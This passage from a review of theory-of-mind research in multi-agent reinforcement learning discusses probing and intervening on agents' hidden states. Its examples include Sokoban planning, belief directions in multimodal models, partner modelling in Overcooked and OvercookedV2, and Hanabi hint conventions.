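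Arithmetic guarantees this much. The experiment is to run the rest of the network from *h*′ and observe what the agent does. If the probe now indicates that a partner is heading for landmark 2, an agent that was also going there should choose a different landmark. Researchers have to state this prediction in advance, since almost any large disturbance will change behaviour somehow. They also need to try shifts of the same size in random directions, which should not produce the predicted change.

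One known weakness of shifting activations along a probe's direction is that the direction may be wrong even if the probe is accurate. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) reports that probes fitted without regularization (a penalty that discourages large weights) favour features that do not behave as expected under intervention. It compares these probes with Distributed Alignment Search, which chooses directions by how well interventions on them work rather than how well they predict labels.

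The other weakness is that the shifted hidden state may be unlike any the network normally produces. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) notes that a direction might control a model's behaviour well even if its value is the same for every real input, in which case it could not represent anything. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) likewise distinguishes between steering a model successfully and recreating a state that it naturally uses.

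An *interchange intervention* reduces this risk by taking the new value from a real situation. If *v* is a direction of length 1, *h* is the present hidden state, and *h*ₛ is the hidden state from another episode, the researcher computes

*h*′ = *h* + (*v* · *h*ₛ − *v* · *h*) *v*

The hidden state now has the value from the other episode along *v* and is otherwise unchanged. In the example above, with *v* = (0.6, 0.8), suppose that *h*ₛ has a score of 0.5. The shift is then 0.5 − (−1) = 1.5, and the new hidden state is (1.9, −0.8), which also has a score of 0.5.

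### Plans in a Sokoban agent

The clearest example of this approach in reinforcement learning involves an agent that plays alone. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied an agent trained on Sokoban, a puzzle in which it must push four boxes onto four targets in an eight-by-eight grid. The agent can't pull boxes, so a careless push may make the puzzle unsolvable. It had no built-in model for predicting the consequences of its actions, but it behaved as if it planned ahead. Bush and colleagues investigated whether it did plan or had only learned good rules of thumb.

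For each square, they probed for the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Each probe's output was up, down, left, right or never. As in the landmark study, the labels came from what happened later, so the probes had to predict the agent's future moves from the network's current hidden state. That state has the same grid layout as the puzzle, with 32 numbers per square in each of the network's three layers. A probe that read a single square in one layer therefore needed only 32 × 5 = 160 weights, so it had little capacity to compute the answer itself.

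The agent never visits most squares again, so "never" is by far the most common label on many boards. Bush and colleagues therefore used *macro F1*, which computes an F1 score for each of the five labels and averages them. If 90% of squares were labelled "never", a probe that always predicted "never" would be 90% accurate. Its F1 would be 0.95 for "never" and 0 for the other four labels, so its macro F1 would be 0.19. Probes on the hidden state had a much higher macro F1 than probes on the raw observation.

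Together, the decoded answers for the whole board formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the agent stand still for its first five steps, the decoded routes became more accurate, as one would expect if the network used the time to improve a plan. During training, the routes became decodable at around the point when the agent started to solve more puzzles if it had extra time.

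Bush and colleagues then designed puzzles that could be solved by either a short route or a longer one. Without intervention, the agent took the short route. The researchers added the probe's direction for "never" to the squares on the short route, and the direction for the appropriate move to the square where the long route began. They counted an intervention as successful only if the agent then solved the puzzle by the long route. They used 200 puzzles in which the agent itself could walk either route, and another 200 in which it could push a box along either route.

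| Layer | Long walk: probe's directions | Long walk: random directions | Long push: probe's directions | Long push: random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random directions, which were similar in length to the probe's, worked surprisingly often, and their success rates varied greatly from one direction to another. Disturbing the squares on the short route may sometimes be enough to make the agent avoid it, whatever the disturbance represents. The strongest evidence therefore comes from the pushing puzzles in layer 3, where the probe's directions usually worked and random ones almost never did. In the examples that Bush and colleagues examined, the decoded plan also changed to the long route, which suggests that the agent made a new plan rather than simply failing to follow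 the old one.

The experiment is a good model for research on theory of mind because the agent learned from reward, the prediction was specific, and the agent still had to complete the whole task after Bush and colleagues altered its plans. But these were plans for the agent's own actions, and Sokoban has no other agent whose plans the agent could represent.

### Belief directions in multimodal language models

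Researchers have altered representations of others' beliefs in language models that take in both video and text. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces the GridToM dataset, in which two agents move between three rooms on a small grid. Each story has a false-belief version, in which the main character misses a change outside its room because the door is closed, and a true-belief version, in which the door is open. The dataset uses 27 maps and varies the agents' positions, orientations and movements to produce 1,296 stories.

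With video and text, GPT-4o answered every false-belief question correctly but only 6.2% of the paired true-belief questions. It seems to have answered as if the character never saw the change, a shortcut that can't be detected with false-belief questions alone. Human participants were right 99.9% of the time on both types.

Li and colleagues probed two smaller models, LLaVA-Next-Video and Qwen2-VL. These models consist of many layers, each with a number of *attention heads*, which are components that combine information from different parts of the input. For every head, the researchers fitted a probe of the form

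*f* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*x* · *θ* + *b*)))

where *x* is the head's output after the model has read the story and a statement about someone's belief, *θ* contains the probe's weights, and *b* is a constant. The label recorded whether the statement was correct. From the middle layers onwards, many heads allowed accurate probes. The researchers picked the heads with the most accurate ones and added *ασθ* to their outputs while the model answered questions, where *σ* is how much the head's output normally varies along that direction. The table shows the effect on questions about one character's belief, with video and text. "Both" is the share of stories for which the model was right about both versions.

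| Model | True belief | False belief | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Next-Video | 53.2% | 42.8% | 0.8% |
| LLaVA-Next-Video, shifted | 63.8% | 51.6% | 22.0% |
| Qwen2-VL | 26.6% | 97.0% | 23.6% |
| Qwen2-VL, shifted | 60.4% | 97.4% | 31.2% |

Before the shift, LLaVA-Next-Video was almost never right about both versions, presumably because it usually gave them the same answer. The shift made it distinguish them more often, but it was still right about both in only 22.0% of stories, below the 25% expected from guessing at random on each question. Qwen2-VL's figures after the shift are inconsistent. A model that is right on 60.4% of one version and 97.4% of the other must be right on both for at least 60.4 + 97.4 − 100 = 57.8% of stories, but the reported figure is 31.2%, so at least one of the three numbers is wrong.

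It is also uncertain what the direction represents. The probes learned to separate correct statements from incorrect ones, so their weights might partly reflect correctness in general. However, Li and colleagues found that shifting the models towards the character's perspective helped more than shifting them towards what an all-seeing observer would know, which is some evidence that the direction concerns the character. A stronger test would be to shift the model from one particular belief to another, for instance from "she thinks he is in the left room" to "she thinks he is in the right room", and check whether it gives a specific wrong answer predicted in advance. Improved accuracy is weaker evidence because many changes could cause it.

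### Interventions on agents that have partners

As of 2026, no published study seems to have read and altered an agent's representation of another agent's goals or beliefs in the way Bush and colleagues did for an agent's own plan. A few experiments on reinforcement learning agents have come close.

Tucker and colleagues trained simulated cars to drive through an intersection, where each car could only go or stop. They fitted a nonlinear probe to predict from a car's hidden state whether another car was next to the intersection. When they removed nearby cars from one car's observations, only 86% of trials ended without a collision. When they then shifted that car's hidden state until the probe gave the true answer, the figure rose to over 99%. The car therefore uses the information that the probe reads, but this information is about whether another car is there, not what its driver wants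 or believes. A useful further test would be to make the hidden state indicate a car that isn't there and see whether the agent stops for it.

In another of their tasks, a "child" that could not move had to communicate its position so that a "parent" could find it. When the researchers gave the child false information about its position, the parent never found the child. Correcting the child's hidden state raised the success rate to as much as 80%, even though nobody had deciphered the messages. This intervention affected what one agent told another, but the altered representation again concerned a position.

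*Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) instead makes each agent estimate specific facts, such as its teammate's position and orientation, and choose its actions from these estimates alone. In a cooking game with two sets of equipment, some pairs of agents learned to divide the work while others cooked separately. Overwriting the estimates about the teammate made the reward collapse for a pair that divided the work, but made no difference to a pair that cooked separately. When the researcher overwrote one estimate at a time, only the teammate's orientation mattered. The result was the same when the replacement orientations were typical of normal play, so unusual inputs were not the cause.

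This is good evidence that some agents act on information about a partner and others do not. However, training supplied the correct value of every fact on the list, and the design forced actions to depend on the agent's estimates of those facts, so the experiment does not show whether an agent trained on reward alone would develop such a representation. An agent can also observe orientation directly, so one that relies on it may be following a behaviour rule, just as a scrub-jay may react to the direction of Polly's head. *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses a similar design, which lets an expert correct an agent's estimates while it acts.

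In *Inter-brain neural dynamics in biological and artificial intelligence systems*, Zhang, Phi and colleagues (2025) studied representations that nobody had specified in advance. They recorded brain activity in pairs of mice and looked for patterns that rose and fell together in both animals. The same analysis of interacting artificial agents found that shared patterns appeared as the agents learned to interact. Disrupting the parts of the networks that contributed to these patterns substantially reduced the agents' social actions. According to UCLA Health's *Study finds parallels between biological and artificial intelligence social behavior*, the shared patterns come from each individual's representation of the other's actions, and not simply from coordinated behaviour. The disruption shows that these parts of the network matter for social behaviour. It does not show whether they represent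 a partner's intentions, its position or merely its presence, because social actions would generally decrease in each case.

### The missing experiment

With a few changes, the landmark task could provide a direct test. The agents would need memory to infer a partner's destination from its movements. The researchers would then collect pairs of episodes that look identical at some moment but have different histories. For example, a partner might stand halfway between landmarks 1 and 2 in both episodes, after moving towards landmark 1 in one and landmark 2 in the other. The rule that everyone goes to the closest landmark gives the same prediction in both, so a probe that tells them apart must be using information the agent has retained from earlier in the episode.

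The researchers would next use an interchange intervention to swap the partner's decoded destination between the two episodes. If the agent had been leaving landmark 1 to its partner and going to landmark 2, it should now do the reverse.

The agent's own plan is a complication. Agents that divide up the landmarks go where their partners do not, so the direction for "my partner is going to landmark 2" probably overlaps with the direction for "I am not going to landmark 2". A shift along it might then change the agent's plan directly, without any inference from the partner's destination. To prevent this, the researchers could fit a second probe to the agent's own destination. If *u* is that probe's direction, scaled to length 1, they would remove the overlap:

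*w*′ = *w* − (*w* · *u*) *u*

They would then shift the hidden state only along *w*′. The agent should still change its destination, but now because the rest of the network has computed the consequences of the partner's new destination. The same shift should have no effect if the partner is too far away to compete for either landmark.

The episode would also have to continue to the end. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a changed action alters the history on which later decisions depend, so measuring a single step may miss the consequences. In this task, the partner will keep walking towards its real destination, and the agent may notice and correct its mistake. How quickly it does so would show whether the agent updates its estimate from new evidence.

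Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) probed agents for their partners' skills in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*. As a related experiment, they proposed starting an agent with the hidden state from the end of an earlier episode to see whether it adapts faster to the same partner. Using a hidden state from an episode with a different partner would be more informative, because the agent should then act in ways that suited the old partner but are mistakes with the new one. However, this would also transfer everything else in the agent's memory, so it could not isolate what the agent represents about the partner.

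Standoff would be a suitable setting for testing beliefs. Researchers could alter only the network's representation of where the rival expects the large treat, and predict which box the player will choose. The same change should have no effect in trials without a rival, where the player's choice depends on its own information about the treats. But the experiment requires an agent that has learned the task from reward, and the standard algorithms that Michelson tried did not master the task.

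A clear success in either setting would show that the agent uses an estimate of its partner's destination or its rival's belief. A failure would be harder to interpret because, as Tucker and colleagues warned, the policy might rely on another copy of the information. Researchers could repeat the test with dropout probes or with several directions at once before concluding that the agent does not use the estimate.

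## Cooperation with unfamiliar partners in Overcooked

The agents that Matiisen and colleagues trained relied on one another's favourite landmarks and did badly when a partner forced them to take a different one. Researchers most often study this kind of failure in Overcooked, a simplified version of a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, count more than 700 papers that use Overcooked to study zero-shot coordination.

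The kitchen is a small grid with onions, plates, one or more pots and a delivery counter. In a common version, the cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, pick it up with a plate and deliver it. They share a reward of 20 points for each soup, and an episode lasts 400 steps. The layouts make cooperation difficult in different ways. In Forced Coordination, one cook has to pass onions across a counter to the other. In Coordination Ring, the cooks walk around a narrow loop and block each other if they go in opposite directions.

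An agent that has only worked with partners that move clockwise may get stuck with one that moves anticlockwise. It could adapt if it worked out from the first few steps how its partner moves, or how good the partner is at each job. However, performance with new partners does not by itself show whether an agent has theory of mind, because the agent can succeed without inferring anything about its partner, or fail for reasons unrelated to inference.

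### Unfamiliar partners and unfamiliar kitchens

Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, illustrate the problem with a guessing game. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses any one of several buttons. Each button has two light bulbs, one odd-numbered and one even-numbered, and the pet determines which of them lights up. Bob sees the lit bulb and has to guess the pet. He can always guess correctly by checking whether the number is odd or even, whichever button Alice pressed. But when the researchers trained ten pairs in self-play and then swapped partners between pairs, the Bobs often failed, because each had only learned about the buttons his own partner used. A Bob that trained with a randomly behaving Alice scored perfectly with every partner, without having to infer anything about Alice.

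Gessler and colleagues suspected that much the same happens in Overcooked. If a new partner leaves a plate on an unusual counter, an agent may fail simply because it has never seen a kitchen in that state. To test this, they trained ten agents in ordinary self-play and another ten in self-play with varied starting points. For the second group, they paired every agent with every other, saved every tenth step of these games, and started the agents' self-play episodes from the saved situations. They repeated this ten times during training. The agents never learned alongside one another, so they could not develop shared habits, but they got used to the situations that other agents create.

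| Layout | Ordinary training: usual partner | Ordinary training: new partner | Varied starts: usual partner | Varied starts: new partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

In the first two layouts, ordinary agents did as well with new partners as with their usual ones, so a good score there doesn't show that an agent infers anything about its partner. In the other three, training from varied starting states raised scores with new partners considerably. Gessler and colleagues conclude that the failures come mostly from unfamiliar situations, and that the original Overcooked is not a suitable test of zero-shot coordination. The evidence is clearest for Forced Coordination, where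 the gap between scores with usual and new partners almost disappeared. In Coordination Ring a gap of 71 points remained, so conflicting habits may still matter.

They also point out that both cooks can see the whole kitchen in the original game. An agent can work out a good plan for both cooks from the current scene alone, and it has difficulty only if its partner has chosen a plan that immediately conflicts with its own.

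### A partner's speed at two jobs

In a better test, the right decision depends on something about the partner that the current scene does not show. Mon-Williams and colleagues divided the cooking into two subtasks, adding ingredients and serving soup, and gave each partner its own speed at each. They set the speed with a cooldown, the number of time steps between the partner's actions. The learning agent has one extra action, which sets its partner's subtask. To make as much soup as possible, the agent has to find out which subtask its partner does faster and assign it that one.

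The agent's network has a memory of 128 units and no component designed to model partners. It learned from the reward for delivered soups, with some extra reward early in training for steps such as putting onions in the pot. The partners did not learn during this training. The agent's own cooldown was 2 for both jobs. When the researchers made the agent faster, it learned a policy that ignored its partner, and when they made it slower, it had trouble learning the task.

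Mon-Williams and colleagues compared this agent with one that had no memory and one that had trained with only a single partner. Across five kitchens, the agent with both memory and varied training partners made the most soup. It also allocated the work better. The faster a partner was at ingredients compared with serving, the more of its time the partner spent on ingredients.

The researchers then tested whether the agent's hidden state contained information about its partner's speed. They recorded episodes with 46 partners in each of the five kitchens. They then fitted linear probes to predict a partner's speed at one subtask from the agent's hidden state, averaged over the episode up to a given moment. At the start of an episode, these probes did no better than probes fitted to random numbers, as one would expect, because the agent hadn't yet seen its partner act. The probes became more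 accurate as the episode went on, and were most accurate for the agent trained with varied partners.

Another agent trained with the same variety of partners but could not set their subtask. Its hidden state contained much less information about the partners' speeds, even less than the hidden state of the agent trained with only one partner.

A made-up example shows why influence could make such a difference. Suppose a team makes 10 soups if the partner does the job it is better at and 4 if it does the other job. An agent that cannot tell partners apart will assign the right job half the time and average 7 soups, so knowing the partner's strengths adds 3 soups per episode. If the agent can't assign jobs, the team averages 7 soups whether or not the agent knows the partner's strengths. In practice, knowing them might still help a little, because the agent could plan its own work around a slow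 partner. But training on reward does little to make a network retain information that barely affects the reward.

The two agents also had different opportunities to observe their partners. The agent with influence could try its partner at both jobs early in the episode. The partner of the agent without influence changed jobs only once, halfway through, so until then the agent had no evidence of how fast its partner was at the other job. Part of the difference may therefore come from a lack of evidence rather than a lack of incentive.

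### How much the probes show

The random numbers are a weak baseline for the probes. A slow partner leads to fewer soups and emptier pots, and a network with memory may carry traces of this even if it has learned nothing about partners. The agent that trained with a single partner is a better baseline for how much information such traces provide. The differences between agents are therefore stronger evidence than the accuracy of any one probe, but they could also reflect the agent's own instructions. An agent that keeps fast servers serving will have a different hidden state with them than with slow servers, and a probe could detect the instruction instead of an estimate of the partner's speed.

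The test partners were also not very new. The training speeds were 1, 2, 3, 4, 7 and 9, and the test speeds were 0, 2, 3, 8 and 10, so two test speeds also occurred in training and the other three were only one step away from a training speed. The test speeds allow just 25 combinations, so the 46 partners used for the probes must include others, perhaps from training. The researchers tested the probes on held-out episodes but did not hold out partners. They also kept only the best of five training runs for each kitchen, so the results show what this kind of agent can learn but not how reliably it learns.

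In a further experiment, Mon-Williams and colleagues tested whether an agent could adapt when its partner changed mid-episode. They trained the agent on 600-step episodes and replaced the partner at an unpredictable moment in half of them. In the test, they replaced a partner that was fast at ingredients and slow at serving with one that had the opposite strengths after 300 steps. Soup production recovered after the switch in all three kitchens tested. The partner mostly worked on ingredients before the switch and mostly served afterwards, and the agent's hidden state came to resemble its state in episodes played entirely with the second kind of partner.

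This shows that the agent's behaviour depends on its current partner. However, a simple rule could produce the same recovery if it told the agent to switch the partner to the other job whenever soup production slows. The researchers could test for this rule by slowing production in another way, such as by blocking a pot. An agent that follows the rule would reassign its partner, while one that tracks the partner's speed would keep the partner in the same job.

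The last experiment used "blind" agents, which could not see their partner and received information only about their own square, the direction they faced and what they were holding. Their partners only prepared ingredients and differed in how often they acted at random. Blind agents with memory and varied training partners made 9.43 soups per episode, compared with 5.8 for those that had trained with a single partner and 1.08 for those without memory. The last figure is weak evidence about how agents respond to partners, because an agent that sees only its own square probably needs memory to cook at all.

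The comparison between 9.43 and 5.8 is more informative, because it shows that practice with varied partners helps even when the agent has to judge its partner by the results. But the test partners acted at random either at most 10% or at least 90% of the time, so the agent only needed to tell good partners from almost useless ones. It could have done so with a rule such as "if there is no soup yet, fetch the onions yourself". Mon-Williams and colleagues say that the blind agents developed internal models of their partners, but they support this with scores rather than probes. These agents also could not assign jobs. Learning about a partner may therefore depend on whether the partner's ability matters to any of the agent's decisions. Influence over the partner is one way to create such a decision.

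In all of these experiments, the agent had to learn about its partner's skill. An agent can estimate a partner's speed by tracking how often the partner acts, without attributing any goal or belief to it. Nobody altered the hidden state, so it remains unknown whether the agent uses the information the probes found.

### Skill in new kitchens and with human partners

Zhang and colleagues found a similar representation of skill in an agent that had to deal with new kitchens as well as new partners. They trained partners in self-play across many randomly generated kitchens and saved each one at an early, middle and late stage. They then trained a new agent with these saved partners to earn reward and to predict the next state of the game, which depends partly on what the partner does.

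A linear classifier could identify a partner's stage of training from this agent's hidden state, and its accuracy rose over the episode. The classifier could not do this for an agent trained in self-play across the same kinds of kitchen. However, that agent had neither varied partners nor the prediction task, so the comparison does not show which of the two produced the representation.

The researchers also compared what the agent did in the same situation with partners of different skill. For example, when the agent is holding an onion in Coordination Ring with a well-trained partner, it tends to drop the onion in the nearest pot. With a poorly trained partner, it prefers to go to the other pot, where the onion completes a soup, so that at least one soup gets cooked. Because the present scene is the same in both cases, the agent must be using something it remembers, although that might be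 how much the team has cooked so far rather than an estimate of the partner's skill.

Zhang and colleagues then had 73 people play with this agent and five others. People scored highest with the new agent and rated it the most adaptable. The researchers also applied the classifier to the agent's hidden state during these games. On average, the players classified as late-stage partners reported the most experience with Overcooked. The researchers acknowledge that the agent represents a partner's broad level of skill, not what that partner intends to do.

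### Variety among training partners

Hedayatian, Bhatt and colleagues tested whether an agent handles new partners better when its training partners are more varied, in a paper in *ToM4AI 2026*, workshop proceedings edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026). They used a search method to find teams that score well but differ in how often they do things such as picking up onions or plates. They compared the resulting set of partners with four sets that other researchers had created by existing methods. For each set, they trained one agent to cooperate with all the partners in it, then tested it with new partners.

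They also devised a behavioural measure of whether an agent models its partners. The agent plays the first half of an episode with partner *i* and the second half with partner *j*. If *J*ᵢⱼ is the average score in these games, and *J*ᵢᵢ the average score when partner *i* stays for the whole episode, the cost of the swap is

Δᵢⱼ = *J*ᵢᵢ − *J*ᵢⱼ

Swapping partners should not lower the average performance of an agent that ignores them, but it should lower that of an agent that has adapted to partner *i*, because that agent starts the second half with the wrong expectations.

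The researchers average Δ over all pairs, which removes the effect of some partners being better than others. Suppose partner 1 contributes 60 points in each half and partner 2 contributes 40. Then *J*₁₁ is 120, *J*₂₂ is 80, and both mixed games score 100. The two values of Δ are 20 and −20, which average to zero. If wrong expectations reduce both mixed games to 90, the values are 30 and −10, and the average is 10.

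| How the training partners were created | Variety in subtasks | Variety in skill | Average cost of a swap | Score with new partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random preferences for certain subtasks | 8.61 | 14.32 | 32.81 | 0.51 |
| Reward for varied actions | 6.65 | 16.97 | 9.82 | 0.47 |
| Reward for different courses of play | 7.24 | 16.24 | 6.59 | 0.46 |
| Different runs and stages of self-play | 7.46 | 16.36 | 11.84 | 0.38 |
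| The new search method | 10.34 | 4.77 | −8.55 | 0.24 |

The partners from the new search method varied most in the subtasks they did, but the agent that trained with them coordinated worst. Its average swap cost was below zero, which suggests that it had learned to ignore its partners. Across the five sets, the score with new partners had a rank correlation of 0.7 with swap cost, 0.3 with variety in skill, and −0.4 with variety in subtasks. Hedayatian and colleagues conclude that training partners should help an agent learn to model others, and that variety alone does not achieve this.

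Five sets are too few to establish this. If the rankings were unrelated, a correlation of at least 0.7 would occur about 12% of the time. The correlation also drops to 0.4 without the new search method. The partners from that method were by far the least varied in skill, so whether they count as the most diverse depends on the measure. A swap can also hurt performance because the new partner takes over a kitchen that someone else has arranged, and Gessler and colleagues showed that unfamiliar situations are enough to make agents fail.

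The choice of test partners may also have affected the ranking. They came from the toolkit in *ZSC-Eval* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which was developed because many researchers create their training and test partners by the same method, making the test unreliable. The toolkit creates test partners by rewarding them for particular behaviours, such as picking up plates. The partners with random preferences were created in a similar way, and the agent that trained with them came first.

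Wang and colleagues also suggest why variety might not help. Two partners can behave very differently and still call for the same response, so the agent gains nothing by telling them apart. They therefore choose test partners that call for different best responses, rather than partners that only behave differently. This explanation fits the result Mon-Williams and colleagues obtained with partners the agent could not influence.

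### Networks trained to predict a partner's intentions

*Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* argues that a single agent trained with many partners tends to settle for one policy that works reasonably well with all of them. The paper demonstrates this with a signalling game of 16 rounds. In each round, Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends Bob one of four letters, using a code that differs from one Alice to the next. Bob either guesses the number, scoring 1 point if he is right and −1 if he is wrong, or passes for 0 points. He is then told the number.

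Guessing at random loses half a point per round on average (¼ − ¾), so a Bob that ignores the code does best by always passing, which scores 0. If each number has its own letter, a Bob that remembers what the letters meant can score at least 13 by passing when it first sees each of three letters and working out the fourth by elimination. As the designers added more Alices to the training, a single Bob had more trouble adapting and moved towards a fixed policy.

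For Overcooked, they instead train several specialists and choose between them during the game. They first group the training partners by how well the partners play together, then train one specialist for each group. The similarity between two pairs of agents is the total score of the two mixed pairs divided by the total score of the two original pairs. If each original pair scores 200 and each mixed pair scores 100, the similarity is 200/400 = 0.5.

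The agent chooses a specialist using networks that predict a partner's intentions, trained on true labels from the game. Each group of partners has its own network, and one general network covers all partners. The agent selects the group whose network gives predictions for the new partner closest to those of the general network. This method matched or beat a single agent in six of seven kitchens when the cooks could see everything, and in all seven when their view was limited.

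The evidence that inferring intentions caused the improvement is weaker. When the designers replaced the full list of 44 intentions with the game's six basic actions, average performance was only slightly lower. A network that only predicts the partner's next move is therefore almost as good at recognising which specialist the partner needs.

Predictions about a partner should matter most when the partner is out of sight. Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, limited each cook's view to a 7-by-7 window in a similar burrito-making game. They gave the agent an extra network with its own memory and trained that network on the partner's true positions and actions to predict where the partner is and what it will do next. The network sends a message to the agent's policy. Reward does not train the network's memory,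 so the policy only learns how to use what the memory contains.

In one kitchen, an agent without predictions of its partner's actions or location scored 181.6 with new partners. Adding action predictions raised the score to 211.0, adding location predictions raised it to 213.2, and adding both raised it to 249.0.

Yang and colleagues also set the message to zero and left the rest of the network unchanged. The agent's choice of actions changed little while the partner was in view, more after the partner had left, and less again after a long absence, when the predictions had become unreliable. Its reward fell most with the partners that were out of view most often. If zeroing the message had merely disrupted the network, the effect should not have depended so much on whether the agent could see its partner.

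The experiments on partner speed lack this kind of causal evidence, but here the researchers built and trained the network to hold the information. The information is also about the partner's location and movements, not the partner's beliefs.

### Recipes that only one cook can see

Gessler and colleagues designed OvercookedV2, a new version of the game in which the cooks do need to learn something from each other. It has several ingredients and a recipe that changes from episode to episode. In the new layouts, only one cook can see the recipe, so the other has to find out what to make, and the cooks can lose points for wrong deliveries.

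The layouts differ in how the uninformed cook can learn the recipe. In the Grounded Coordination layouts, the informed cook can press a button that shows the recipe to both, for a small penalty. The Test-Time layouts have no such button, but the cooks can tell whether a delivery was correct, so they can work out a system of signals as they play. In the Demo Cook layouts, the uninformed cook has to watch which ingredients its partner puts in the pot.

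The table compares ordinary self-play with the best of the four training methods that Gessler and colleagues tried. The last column shows a more recent result from *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026).

| Layout | Self-play: usual partner | Self-play: new partner | Best of four methods: new partner | Program written by Claude Fable 5.1: new partner |
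|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded Coordination Simple | 154 | −55 | 46 | 134 |
| Grounded Coordination Ring | 164 | −12 | 6 | 130 |
| Test-Time Simple | 145 | −81 | 6 | 172 |
| Test-Time Wide | 194 | −30 | 23 | 218 |
| Demo Cook Simple | 172 | 36 | 112 | 196 |
| Demo Cook Wide | 195 | 40 | 62 | 203 |

Self-play agents developed private signals, such as putting a certain ingredient on the middle counter, that a new partner could not interpret. Varied starting points had fixed most of the trouble with new partners in the original game, but they did not in these layouts. In Test-Time Simple, agents with varied starts scored 161 with their usual partner and −55 with a new one. These layouts therefore test more than familiarity with the kitchen. The uninformed cook has to infer what its partner knows from the partner's behaviour, or at least act as if it did. In the Demo Cook layouts, the behaviour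 rule "use the ingredients your partner uses" would be enough.

Chirra and colleagues asked language models to write a program for each cook instead of training a network to play. The models could test and revise a program for up to two hours, but only by letting it play with itself. Programs from separate runs then played together without further help from the models. Programs written by the four strongest models scored higher with new partners than all four earlier methods in every layout. Programs by different models also worked well together.

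Some of this success may come from shared assumptions. Language models learn from much of the same text, so two programs might use the same signal for the same recipe without either adapting to the other. Chirra and colleagues acknowledge that shared knowledge may help, but found that GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six layouts, so it is unlikely to have simply memorised solutions. They also found code in the programs that models how a partner will respond, detects when the partner departs from an agreed signal, and then tries to establish a new one. Because these steps are written in code, researchers can read what a program records about its partner without fitting a probe.

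## Hidden-information games: beliefs, conventions and messages

In some OvercookedV2 kitchens, only one of the two cooks knows the recipe. In the card game Hanabi, every player lacks information that the others have, because players see everyone's cards except their own. Bard, Foerster and colleagues proposed Hanabi as a benchmark in *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) because they believed that good play depends on reasoning about what others believe and intend. Aru and colleagues suspected that there are shortcuts around this reasoning, but did not name one.

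Hanabi is a cooperative game for two to five players. The deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2, 3 and 4, and one 5. The players build one stack per colour, from 1 up to 5, and score a point for each card in the stacks, so a perfect score is 25. On each turn a player gives a hint, discards a card or plays one. To give a hint, the player names a colour or a rank and points out all the matching cards in one other player's hand. Each hint uses one of eight tokens, and the team recovers a token by discarding a card or completing a stack. The team loses one of three lives when a player plays a card that does not fit, and a team that loses all three scores zero.

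Bard and colleagues calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game, too few to tell one another both the colour and rank of every card they need to play. Good players therefore have to learn more from a hint than its literal content.

### One hint, two readings

Suppose Anna and Ben have just started a two-player game, and Anna tells Ben that his fourth card is red. Ben sees no red cards in Anna's hand, so his card could be any of the ten red ones. Three of those are 1s, the only cards he can play now. The card therefore has a 30% chance of being playable, based only on the literal content of Anna's message.

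Ben can also ask why Anna chose this hint. If he thinks she would give it 90% of the time when the card is playable and 10% of the time when it is not, Bayes' rule gives

*P*(playable | hint) = (0.9 × 0.3) / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7) = 0.79

But Anna and Ben may have practised together until "red" came to mean "discard your first card". The hint is then an arbitrary code for an action, unrelated to the red card. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives a similar example, in which "blue" means "play the first card from the left".

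| Ben's reading | What he assumes about Anna | Chance that the red card is playable | What he does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal | She gives hints at random | 30% | Waits for another hint |
| Intention | She usually points out playable cards | 79% | Plays the red card |
| Code | By "red" she means "discard your first card" | 30% | Discards his first card |

Ben can work out the second reading in his first game with Anna, because he knows she can see his card and wants the team to score. To work out the code, he would need to have played with her before. Bard and colleagues observe that human beginners play partly identified cards in their first game, and they take this as a sign that people consider the hinter's perspective. A trained agent that does the same might only have learned the rule "play any card that a hint points out".

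Experienced players also use a move called the finesse, which relies on a false belief. Anna tells Cara that one of her cards is a 2. The only 2 that would fit is white, so Cara will probably assume that hers is white and play it. Ben, whose turn comes before Cara's, can see that her card is the red 2, which does not fit because nobody has played the red 1. Since Anna would have no reason to lead Cara into a mistake, he concludes that he must be holding the red 1, probably as his newest card. He plays it, and Cara's red 2 now fits. To find this move, Ben has to predict Cara's false belief and realise that Anna predicted it too.

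### High scores without mind-reading

Bard and colleagues tested three learning agents. Rainbow and ACHA are general reinforcement learning methods, while BAD explicitly updates a shared belief about the cards after every action. In two-player self-play, Rainbow scored 20.64, ACHA 22.73 and BAD 23.92. With five players, Rainbow scored 15.26 and ACHA 16.80, but they had no result for BAD.

A hand-written program called WTFWThat averaged 24.89 points with five players and got a perfect score in 91.5% of games. It uses a trick from mathematical puzzles, which is easiest to explain with a related program, HatBot. HatBot assigns a number to each piece of advice, such as "play your second card". Suppose there are eight pieces of advice, and Anna's advice would be number 3 for Ben and number 6 for Cara. The sum is 9, and subtracting 8 leaves 1, so Anna gives a hint that stands for 1. Ben sees Cara's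 cards and works out that her number is 6. He subtracts 6 from 1 and adds 8 to get his own number, 3. Cara finds hers in the same way.

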